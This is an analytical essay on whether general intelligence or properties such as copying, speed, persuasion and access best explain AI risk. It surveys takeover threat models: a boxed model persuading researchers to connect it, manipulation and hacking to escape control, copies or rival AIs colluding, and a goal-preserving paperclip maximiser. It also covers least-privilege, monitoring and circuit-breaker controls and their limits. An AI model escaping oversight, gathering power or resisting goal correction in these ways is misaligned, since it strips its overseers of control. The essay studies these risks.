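# Is intelligence the right concept for analysing AI risk, or do copying, speed and persuasion matter more?

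## What "intelligence" means in arguments about AI risk

Research on AI risk is the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse, or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Much of this literature focuses on how intelligent the systems will become. Intelligence here usually means general intelligence, the ability to perform well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and the worst cases involve machines with far more of that ability than people have. Critics reply that the danger depends more on other properties. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly. Programs can also run fast, persuade people and pursue a goal for a long time, and their owners can connect them to bank accounts and power stations.

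Two imaginary cases illustrate the disagreement. In one, a laboratory has a single model that is better than any specialist in every subject. It sits on an isolated machine, has no tools, and can only print text for two researchers to read. In the other, a company runs ten thousand copies of a model about as good as a competent junior employee, and has given them access to its email accounts, source code and payment system. The ten thousand copies seem more dangerous, at least in the short term, but ranking systems by intelligence alone puts the isolated model first. Defenders of that ranking answer that such an able model would persuade one of the researchers to connect it, and would then acquire everything the copies have and more. Much of the dispute is over how convincing this answer is, and whether it still holds for far less capable systems.

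### Two definitions

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the field much of its vocabulary, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In a draft of the paper he published as *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom (1997) had already described it as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in almost all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what such an intellect would consist of, and allowed that a network of computers could count as one.

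Bostrom's definition sets a threshold but does not supply a scale. The usual reference for a scale is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Legg and Hutter sought a measure that would apply to any machine. They collected ten definitions by psychologists, summarised what these had in common as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expressed that sentence mathematically.

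In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins have a strong bias, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this format, and the agent's score over all of them is

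$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything that has happened so far. Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence". μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

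The weighting rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that records which actions brought reward after each observation would outscore it. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest, but no one can build it because no computer can calculate K. For the same reason, no one can calculate Υ exactly. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference computer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and success in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that motivates the factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. The omissions that matter for risk would remain under any weighting.

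### What the formula leaves out

Running the same rule π on a thousand computers gives each copy the same Υ as the original, because the formula scores the rule and has no term for the number of copies. Legg and Hutter do not discuss copying, but this follows from what they wrote. They put no restriction on an agent's inner workings, so one may also score all thousand copies as a single agent, which will do better than one copy wherever pooled thought leads to a better choice. That score still leaves out the copies' ability to take more actions at once. The formal set-up fixes the list of possible actions before the agent is tested, so the capacity to send a thousand emails in the same minute is a feature of the test rather than of the agent.

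The formula leaves out speed in a similar way, because it counts cycles rather than elapsed time. An agent that needs a microsecond for each move and one that needs a century get the same score if they make the same moves. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately. They considered several definitions that mention limited time or computing power and judged the addition "either superfluous, or wrong", arguing that people do not normally judge a thing's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. A rat with human-level abilities, they remark, would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They accept that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would also count as highly intelligent if it performed well. The only speed they do count is the number of cycles an agent needs in order to learn. Time could be included by having a slow agent emit an empty action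 while it thinks, but the score would then depend on the length of a cycle, which the definition does not fix. In a real conflict, such as one between a bank and an intruder in its network, both sides act in the same real time, so speed can matter even though the score leaves it out.

The definition leaves out access and motive as well. An action's possible effects depend on the environment μ, so a model's tools and passwords are part of μ. The environment also supplies the reward, and the framework assumes that the agent tries to maximise it. A high Υ therefore doesn't indicate what a system would attempt if nobody gave it a goal. These omissions aren't defects in a definition of intelligence, but they mean that two systems with the same score can differ enormously in how much harm they could do.

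### The standard argument, step by step

The case for worrying about superintelligence has many versions. A fairly standard one, assembled mostly from Bostrom's work, runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate the other animals because of their *intelligence*.
2. Machines can come to have far more *intelligence* than humans, perhaps quickly, once they have enough of it to improve their own design.
3. Far greater *intelligence* brings far greater power over the world.
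4. Almost any level of *intelligence* can go together with almost any final goal (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis), so a highly intelligent machine need not want what people want.
5. For most final goals it is useful to survive and to gather resources, and an *intelligent* agent will act accordingly (instrumental convergence).
6. So a *superintelligence* whose goals differ from ours would have both the motive and the means to overpower humanity.

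The word "intelligence" occurs in every step, but its meaning changes. In step 1 it means whatever separates people from chimpanzees, which plausibly includes language and the habit of teaching children. In step 2 it is a quantity that engineers can increase. In step 4 it has to mean only skill at reaching goals, without any wisdom about which goals to have. An argument that switches between these meanings could fail even if all six of its steps are plausible.

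The argument depends mostly on the move from step 1 to step 3. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) credited humanity's position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to muscles or teeth. His later book of the same title adds that the human advantage over other species was slight and worked by allowing better cultural transmission. He infers that a much larger advantage would bring extreme power. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one instalment of Katja Grace's online reading guide to the book, a reader asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when the decisive change may have been a specific improvement in storing and communicating information. This is a good question, but it offers little reassurance about AI. If humans succeeded by passing on what others had learned, machines that can share memories directly might have the decisive advantage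 without being any cleverer than we are.

The conclusion can also be stated without the word "intelligence". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that "sufficiently advanced" AI might be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. This wording leaves open what makes the AI advanced. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, calls the argument from superintelligence the "standard" one but sets it aside, because he thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through their numbers if they coordinated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are far less alarmed, also want to talk about power instead of intelligence.

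Step 3 is easier to examine if we distinguish four terms. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it to a task. *Propensity* is what it tends to do. An *affordance* is a tool, permission, resource or connection that someone has given it. *Power* is the ability to modify one's environment, and it depends on tools, resources and position as well as on capability. The isolated model in the opening example has immense capability, almost no affordances and, for now, very little power. The ten thousand office copies have modest capability and a good deal of power, and whether anyone should worry about them this week depends on their propensities. Step 3 amounts to the claim that a system with enough capability will gain affordances, and hence power. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim, and its truth depends partly on how hard the people in charge make it for a capable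 system to gain them.

### What the classic account already contained

Arguments about AI risk already include the speed, number and persuasion that critics bring up. Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. The advantages Bostrom lists for digital minds include components about ten million times faster than neurons, unlimited duplication and, for some designs, shared memory.

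The forms suit different jobs. Grace's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when the work divides into parts, but it requires more communication and never makes any single worker faster. The guide suggests that a fast system can therefore do at least as well as a comparable crowd at anything a crowd can do. A commenter on the same page doubted the value of numbers for another reason. Using four lists of major advances, the commenter claimed that output per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries, though one of them knew of no readily available evidence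 that would decide between the explanations. The first commenter thought citation patterns did decide it, arguing that researchers gain fame in proportion to the fame they already have, which would leave little for the easier discoveries to explain.

Bostrom keeps all three under one name because he argues that any of them could eventually build the others. Their "direct reach" differs, since each is good at different tasks, but this ability to build the others gives them the same "indirect reach". If so, it matters little in the long run which comes first. But building the others takes time, hardware and freedom from interference, none of which is a kind of intelligence. The argument for a single name is weakest before any system has had the chance to build the others.

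The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence, because more parallel hardware can always supply more speed. He thought a task such as pattern recognition requires efficient and reliable retrieval from memory. Legg and Hutter's formula supports his view of speed. If he is right, a risk analyst must still track speed, but separately from intelligence.

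The book's sixth chapter also names the "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8* lists six: intelligence amplification, for improving itself; strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition; social manipulation, which includes persuasion, for winning support and escaping human control; hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure; technology research, which could yield weapons; and economic productivity, for gaining wealth. The powers can also substitute for one another. An AI with enough social skill could recruit human researchers to improve it, and one with enough money could hire them. A system might therefore start with a single narrow superpower and low general ability, which makes general ability a less reliable warning sign.

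### Sorting the rivals

Critics propose four kinds of properties in place of intelligence, and it helps to ask whether a more intelligent system would automatically have more of each.

Persuasion, changing what people believe or do through communication, is a cognitive skill. Bostrom's 1997 definition of intelligence included social skills, and persuasion is presumably one of them. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment in which reward depends on persuading someone is as good a test of intelligence as any other. Persuasion is therefore arguably part of intelligence, and the question is whether it improves at the same rate as the other parts or can improve faster.

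Because AI systems are software, they can be copied, run fast and directly share what one instance (a single running copy) has learned. Copyability is not part of intelligence, since a pocket-calculator program can be copied perfectly and a human genius cannot be copied at all. Copying multiplies whatever ability is already there, so its importance depends on that ability.

Agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps without direction, is largely a disposition. It also takes some skill, since a system that loses track of its plan after ten minutes cannot pursue a goal for a week. But a system may have the skill and seldom use it, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, a system's level of intelligence does not determine its goals.

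Access and resources depend on a system's situation. The same model can have a great deal of both one day and neither the next, after an administrator revokes its passwords. People directly decide how much of each a system has, at least until it can gain access for itself.

People debating AI risk tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether intelligence is a sound concept, one that picks out something real that machines can have more or less of. The second is whether people who analyse risk should organise their work around it. Answering the first does not settle the second. Horsepower is a sound concept, but an insurer setting premiums for lorries may still learn more from the driver's record and hours on the road. And even a rough, disputed concept can be a useful warning sign if the dangerous properties happen to rise along with it. Evidence on the second question comes from comparisons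 that hold ability fixed while varying the number of copies, speed, persuasive skill, agency or access, and from cases in which a change in one of these determined whether harm occurred.

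## Arguments that the concept of intelligence misleads, and the replies

### One scale or many?

Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *WIRED*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He objects to graphs like the one in Bostrom's book, which show intelligence as a single line with a small animal at one end, a genius further along, and room beyond for machines. Intelligence, he says, consists of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short- and long-term memory, and different creatures have them in different mixtures. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive. No one has a measure that combines all the kinds, so no one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and Kelly concludes that we can't place a machine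 above or below a person either. He adds the engineering principle that no design can be best at everything, so specialised minds will always outperform a general-purpose one.

The best-known reply to this way of thinking is a joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which offers seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. According to one proof, "human-level largeness" is a confused idea, because largeness could mean height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and any machine will exceed humans on some and fall short on others. A footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". The paper is dated 1 April, three weeks before Kelly's essay, so it was mocking a type of argument already in circulation.

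The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls the parody its favourite response to this objection and adds examples of its own, such as a snake forty feet long and six inches wide. No one can say whether the snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The group takes the same view of minds. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone trying to predict what the two will do needs to know this.

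The parody shows that "there is no single measure" does not imply "there is no comparison". It doesn't show that intelligence is like size in the respects that matter. Some invented scores for three AI systems, out of 100, help to separate the cases:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 45 |
| C | 95 | 90 | 20 |

System B is at least as good as A at everything, and we can say that it *dominates* A. Suppose someone gives the three skills weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and adds up the weighted scores. B's lead over A is then

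$$20w_1 + 20w_2 + 5w_3$$

which is positive for any positive weights. Nor does the result depend on adding scores up, or on the units. Any overall index that goes up whenever one of the scores goes up will put B ahead. So "B is more intelligent than A" has a clear meaning even though nobody has supplied a single scale. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the phrase in just this way. He grants that intelligence has many dimensions, and takes an increase in it to mean an increase on one or more of them without a decrease on any other.

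Comparing B and C is different, because each outscores the other on at least one skill. With equal weights, C leads by 68.3 to 65. If negotiation gets half the weight and the other two skills a quarter each, B leads by 60 to 56.25. If the other two skills always share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes C when negotiation has about 41 per cent of the weight. Kelly is right about this pair, because which of them is smarter depends on what the ability is for.

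It is too much to expect advanced AI to strictly dominate people, meaning to be at least as good on every dimension. With enough dimensions there will always be some exception, just as a tree shrew presumably does something better than Mozart did. The AI Futures Project needs only the weaker claim that nobody has any reason to use the weights that would reverse the ranking. In the table, A overtakes C only if negotiation carries about 65 per cent of the weight, and with wider gaps the required weight would soon become absurd. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" also allows for exceptions.

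Kelly himself seems to allow for such a comparison. He predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single system will do everything better than we do. He may well be right, but if he is wrong, "smarter than humans" would have an obvious use as a description of a system that does. His principle about trade-offs gives the prediction only weak support, because trade-offs bind when a designer has a fixed budget of weight, money or computing power. A designer whose budget grows tenfold can improve everything at once, or can put a hundred specialised programs behind one interface. Statistical evidence is needed to establish whether the abilities of real AI systems rise together.

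So Kelly has not shown that superhuman AI is a meaningless idea, but he has a good objection to judging danger by one overall ranking as long as some systems are better at some skills and worse at others. If breaking into a bank takes programming skill, the bank should worry about C even though C negotiates very badly. An average that included negotiating would make C look safer than it is.

### Power instead of intelligence

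Like Kelly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single line, but their main objection would hold even if it could. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that the quantity to track is power, not intelligence. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools.

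They then restate the usual worry without the word:

capability → power → loss of control

As AI capabilities keep increasing, AI systems may gain more and more power, and people may lose control as a result. This is true whether or not the capabilities are "superhuman". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, which leaves two ways to intervene. People can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, or they can try to ensure that powerful systems don't act against human interests. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people who worry about superintelligence have given up hope of keeping power from capable systems, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to make systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment too brittle to be the main defence and want to focus on keeping capable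 systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

They would do this with fairly ordinary engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task requires. Monitoring alerts people when a system departs from expected behaviour, circuit breakers halt it at a preset threshold, and designers can make important actions reversible. Other defences are outside the AI. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, it can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's mail filter and browser can still block the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on how organisations adopt technology. An organisation would immediately stop using a robot that stole paperclips after being told to fetch them "as quickly as possible". A system would have to work well on smaller decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

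The AI Futures Project isn't sure how much the choice of word matters, since Narayanan and Kapoor end up discussing dangerously capable systems anyway. It disputes their confidence that people will withhold power from AI. It argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast power is handed over, so the caution of hospitals is weak evidence. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their institutions' involvement, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner only briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are the AI laboratories, governments and the military. Narayanan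 and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission because their argument is about who will hand over power.

The usage figures are weaker evidence about power than they look. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription, so the program has some influence but no authority. The Grok episode is mixed evidence, because the owner did shut the system down when it misbehaved, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but its quick return fits badly with the idea that systems must earn their access. The examples do establish that, where no regulator prevents it, many people will use a system for serious purposes before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

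The AI Futures Project thinks these precautions are valuable while AI systems are close to human level but would fail against much more capable ones. It compares the situation to facing Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, with defences prepared for ordinary criminals. Ordinary computer security is designed on the assumption that attackers have limited resources and that the defender's own software, such as a spam filter, isn't secretly working for them. An intelligence agency can't assume that its staff are loyal, so it checks their loyalty however good its computer security is. The analogy supports both limiting what AI systems can access and checking whether they are loyal, since a moderately capable system may never get past the access controls.

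The question of loyalty also affects the most striking claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Garfinkel and colleagues had parodied this kind of argument by reasoning that no machine can be larger than the same machine and a human together, so size researchers should concentrate on stilts. The claim is partly right, because a person with an AI adviser can always do at least as well as the adviser by taking its advice. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the person can hardly do better than defer. The team then plays as well as the machine, but the human decides nothing. The comparison also assumes that the adviser is on the human's side. The AI Futures Project imagines two countries whose defensive AI systems have goals of their own and strike a deal with each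 other. People with AI are the right standard of comparison for crime or accidents involving obedient tools, but not for the risk that the tools disobey, because that standard assumes they are obedient.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace makes a more careful comparison, between AI agents, which pursue goals, and people using AI tools that do not. An art-making agent would be much faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If the gap is often this small, there is less pressure to hand work to agents, and society has more time to deal with any loss of control. Grace acknowledges that it may be impossible to train some abilities into a system without also producing an agent. She also acknowledges that tools are clumsier than built-in skills. For example, someone might skip a sum because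 the calculator is in another room. She thinks this clumsiness matters for quick, minor tasks and much less for a single large decision.

The size of the gap also depends on how far performance can rise above the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little room for improvement in many areas, including political forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests, and they think superhuman speed rarely matters. The AI Futures Project replies that people have repeatedly mistaken the best performance so far for the best possible. A commenter on its page, who broadly agreed with it, pointed out that its own analogies suggest diminishing returns, since athletes improve by smaller and smaller margins and an aircraft carrier isn't exponentially bigger than the Titanic. Neither side has a theory that predicts how far above human performance the limits are.

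#### Does capability bring power?

Whether greater intelligence leads to dominance is an empirical question, and Grace collects some evidence for doubting that it does. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which hardly amounts to dominance. Elected politicians are, on average, only somewhat more intelligent than their voters. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh them.

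These observations are a fair reply to the claim that the cleverest party always wins, but they are weaker evidence about large gaps in intelligence. The income figures compare people within a narrow range of ability who live under the same laws, most of whom can hire one another. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, whereas people and elephants do compete, and elephants now live mostly where people let them. There is more than one explanation for that, as we discuss later.

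Power over nature has further requirements. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, he says, and cells take their own time to grow however cleverly one thinks about them. Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a related point with a little mathematics. Skills like hacking and manipulation depend partly on prediction, and he models prediction with Bayes' rule:

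$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(H | D) is its probability afterwards. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is their overall probability. A system can improve its predictions by calculating Bayes' rule more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. But its calculation can't become more accurate than exact, or faster than its hardware allows. It also has no intelligent way to choose a better prior without learning from data, so in the end it needs more hardware and more data, both of which come from outside.

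Benthall infers that a machine could not set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own program. This may not follow even for a machine working alone, since most realistic problems can't be calculated exactly and there could be a great deal of room for improvement before reaching the limits. AI developers also buy hardware and data for their systems rather than leaving the systems to find them alone. But his analysis does show that Narayanan and Kapoor's chain also runs in reverse, because access to computers and data is a form of power and increases capability.

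A capable AI system may take power, for example by stealing passwords, or people may give it power, which requires no misbehaviour by the system. The more capable a system is, the more useful it becomes with a company credit card, so each improvement gives its owner another reason to hand one over. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end is "an ever-present temptation". They expect the damage caused by errors to limit how often companies do this. That seems plausible when a company bears the damage from its own errors, but much less so when the damage falls on other people, which is why they also want regulation.

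I think their main point is right about the present: what a system can reach is a better guide to the harm it could do now than any measure of its intelligence. Capability still matters for later, because it is one of the causes of power. Breadth of ability matters in particular, and their chain leaves out this contribution of general intelligence. An administrator can stop a narrow program by denying it the one resource it needs, but a system with many skills can look for a substitute, perhaps by persuading an employee when it fails to guess the password.

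### An equivocation in the risk argument

The word "intelligence" shifts its meaning in the course of the standard argument, as the previous section noted. In a 2021 article in the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the shift is fatal. Häggström, who replied the same year, sets out their version of the argument, which has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
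2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, that is, a risk to the survival or future of humanity.

Write G for general intelligence, which covers every cognitive ability that matters, and I for *instrumental intelligence*, skill at reaching whatever goal one happens to have. Müller and Cannon say that the argument is plausible only if we read it like this:

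1. Machines may come to have superhuman G, and humans could not control them.
2. For every level of I and every goal, there could be an agent that has both.
3. Therefore there could be an uncontrollable machine with superhuman G and a goal that is disastrous for us.

The conclusion no longer follows, because G may include some ability that I lacks and that rules out disastrous goals. Müller and Cannon think ethical reasoning is such an ability. They argue that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, which surely include ethics, so a superintelligence would be better than we are at ethics. It would recognise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would do something better instead. They also consider using G in both premises or I in both, but tentatively conclude that neither change repairs the argument.

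Häggström thinks the second repair works, because he can't find any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He goes through the possibilities that Müller and Cannon offer their opponents. The first, that a superintelligence would be unable to reflect on its goals, contradicts the definition. The second is that it would revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, which he rules out because on his account a goal is what a system acts towards. The third is that it would be able to reflect but never do so, which he regards as an open question that may depend on the design. The last is that it would reflect and keep its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.

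He defends this with a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips, and switching to ecosystems would almost always mean fewer of them, so it doesn't switch. He allows exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it complies. The machine then rewrites its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

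Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that a Go-playing superintelligence should be able to work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that it has negative utility. Häggström answers that the machine can consider the second thought but would conclude that it is false, since for this machine "negative utility" means fewer games won. He argues that higher intelligence makes false beliefs harder to reach, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese.

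This reply depends on the machine having no standard of value beyond its own goal, as Häggström acknowledges. The paperclip machine would reform if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent who knew them would act on them. Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". When a colleague raised this possibility, he replied that a machine which reformed could never really have had paperclips as its final goal, but he admits that this answer is somewhat circular. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three are true, we might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing people with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

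I think Häggström successfully answers the charge of equivocation. If both premises are about skill at reaching goals, "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, and anyone who still thinks intelligence guarantees good behaviour has to defend the Tall Order. But the repaired argument shows less than people often think. Any level of skill can go with any goal, but we can't infer from this which goals training will produce. Häggström accordingly concludes only that the risk is above zero. He puts it at around 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but that figure rests on arguments in a separate book. The repaired argument also still needs a reason to think that humans could not control a machine that is very good at reaching its goals, which brings us back to the question of what the machine could get access to.

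The paperclip example also depends on the machine having a single, fixed final goal by which to judge proposed changes. Häggström doubts that people have final goals at all, and thinks this is partly why outside influences change our aims so easily. An AI system with a jumble of half-formed tendencies might be just as changeable, for better or worse. To know whether a system resembles the paperclip machine, we would have to study its propensities, because measuring its intelligence would not help.

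Benthall more or less recommends avoiding equivocation by no longer using the word "intelligence". He notes that only certain tasks matter to the argument for an intelligence explosion, including the "superpowers" on Bostrom's list, and that researchers can investigate how hard it is to improve at each. But researchers who study the tasks separately may miss what happens when one system can do all of them.

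### Brains or accumulated knowledge

Grace thinks the standard argument gets the history wrong in its first step, which credits human dominance to intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of that intelligence was his own. He benefits from what other people discovered and passed on, and from banks, markets and messaging systems that let millions of strangers cooperate. A modern genius doesn't live very differently from Bob. Grace infers that a single human's intelligence is worth almost nothing without a society.

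If Grace is right, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, working on it. Someone who expects a slightly superhuman machine to invent new weapons by itself is confusing what a person can do with what a society can do, which Grace describes as an error of a factor of about a hundred thousand. Being twice as clever as everyone else lets you buy a larger share of existing technology, not technology that is twice as good. An AI system may not even get that larger share, because its owners will normally sell its work and keep the money.

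Alice and Bob have roughly the same kind of brain but live in different societies. Bob's dog lives in the same house as Bob, surrounded by the same inventions, but has a different kind of brain and can't order a drink. So accumulated knowledge explains why Bob has more power than Alice, but using that knowledge takes a certain kind of brain. Both matter, and asking which of them made humans dominant is a bit like asking whether the length or the width of a field is responsible for its area. The AI systems that people worry about can read, so they can use accumulated knowledge as Alice and Bob can, and as the dog can't.

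Reading the internet gives an AI system a good part of humanity's accumulated knowledge from the start. It may miss some of what people learn by copying habits or working alongside each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that organisations never write down much of what they know. But Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass people at extracting information from this shared knowledge and at coordinating, and so may be even better placed to compete with us than the account based on individual brains suggests.

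She also expects that the results of greater intelligence will not look like the achievements of a society "unless it is a society-scale entity". A hundred thousand copies of a program, working together and sharing what each learns, might be such an entity, though one copy on one machine is not. For an AI system, the step from individual to society therefore depends on how easily it can be copied, how much hardware is available and how well the copies can coordinate. Humans took thousands of generations to make that step, and had to raise and educate every participant.

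Bob can also own property, sign contracts and vote, and people listen to him. Grace points out that AI systems will have such advantages only if people grant them, and that without legal rights they may find it hard to trade or take part in politics. This constrains AI systems, at least those that gain power by participating in the economy. It is less of a constraint on a system that can work through a willing human, or on the owner of the hundred thousand copies, who already has all the usual rights.

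The philosopher Stephen Cave has a different objection to the idea that intelligence explains who rules. In his history of the concept, Europeans justified colonial rule, and men their authority over women, by claiming to be more intelligent. He suspects that this old association between intelligence and dominance now feeds the fear of superintelligence. His history is a good reason to be careful with the word, especially when ranking people, but it has little bearing on how dangerous a machine would be. A program able to break into a bank could still do so if we stopped using the word "intelligence". Garfinkel and colleagues parody arguments like Cave's in one of their seven proofs: evolution taught our ancestors to fear anything bigger than themselves, so the belief in very large machines must be false.

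## Statistical studies of whether AI models have one general ability

Test scores can help to check Kelly's claim that intelligence is not one scale. If the models that are best at mathematics are usually also the best at reading, programming and law, one overall ranking loses little information. If not, people who rely on it will often worry about the wrong model. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century. They found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single statistical dimension, the *general factor*, accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. Researchers have since applied these methods to language models, treating each model as if it were a person sitting the tests.

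### Extracting a general factor

Suppose that four models take four tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Knowledge | Reading | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 70 | 10 | 16 |
| Q | 50 | 60 | 30 | 8 |
| R | 70 | 80 | 70 | 32 |
| S | 90 | 90 | 50 | 24 |

The tests differ in difficulty and in how widely they spread the models, so we first *standardise* the scores. For each test, we subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures the spread. The knowledge test has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so P's 30 becomes (30 − 60)/22.4, or −1.34. Doing this for every score gives:

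| Model | Knowledge | Reading | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| Q | −0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| S | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

To find the correlation between two tests, we multiply each model's two standardised scores and average the four products. A result of 1 means that the tests move exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For knowledge and reading the products are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.8, so the correlation is 0.8. The full set, with the tests in the same order as in the table, is

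$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

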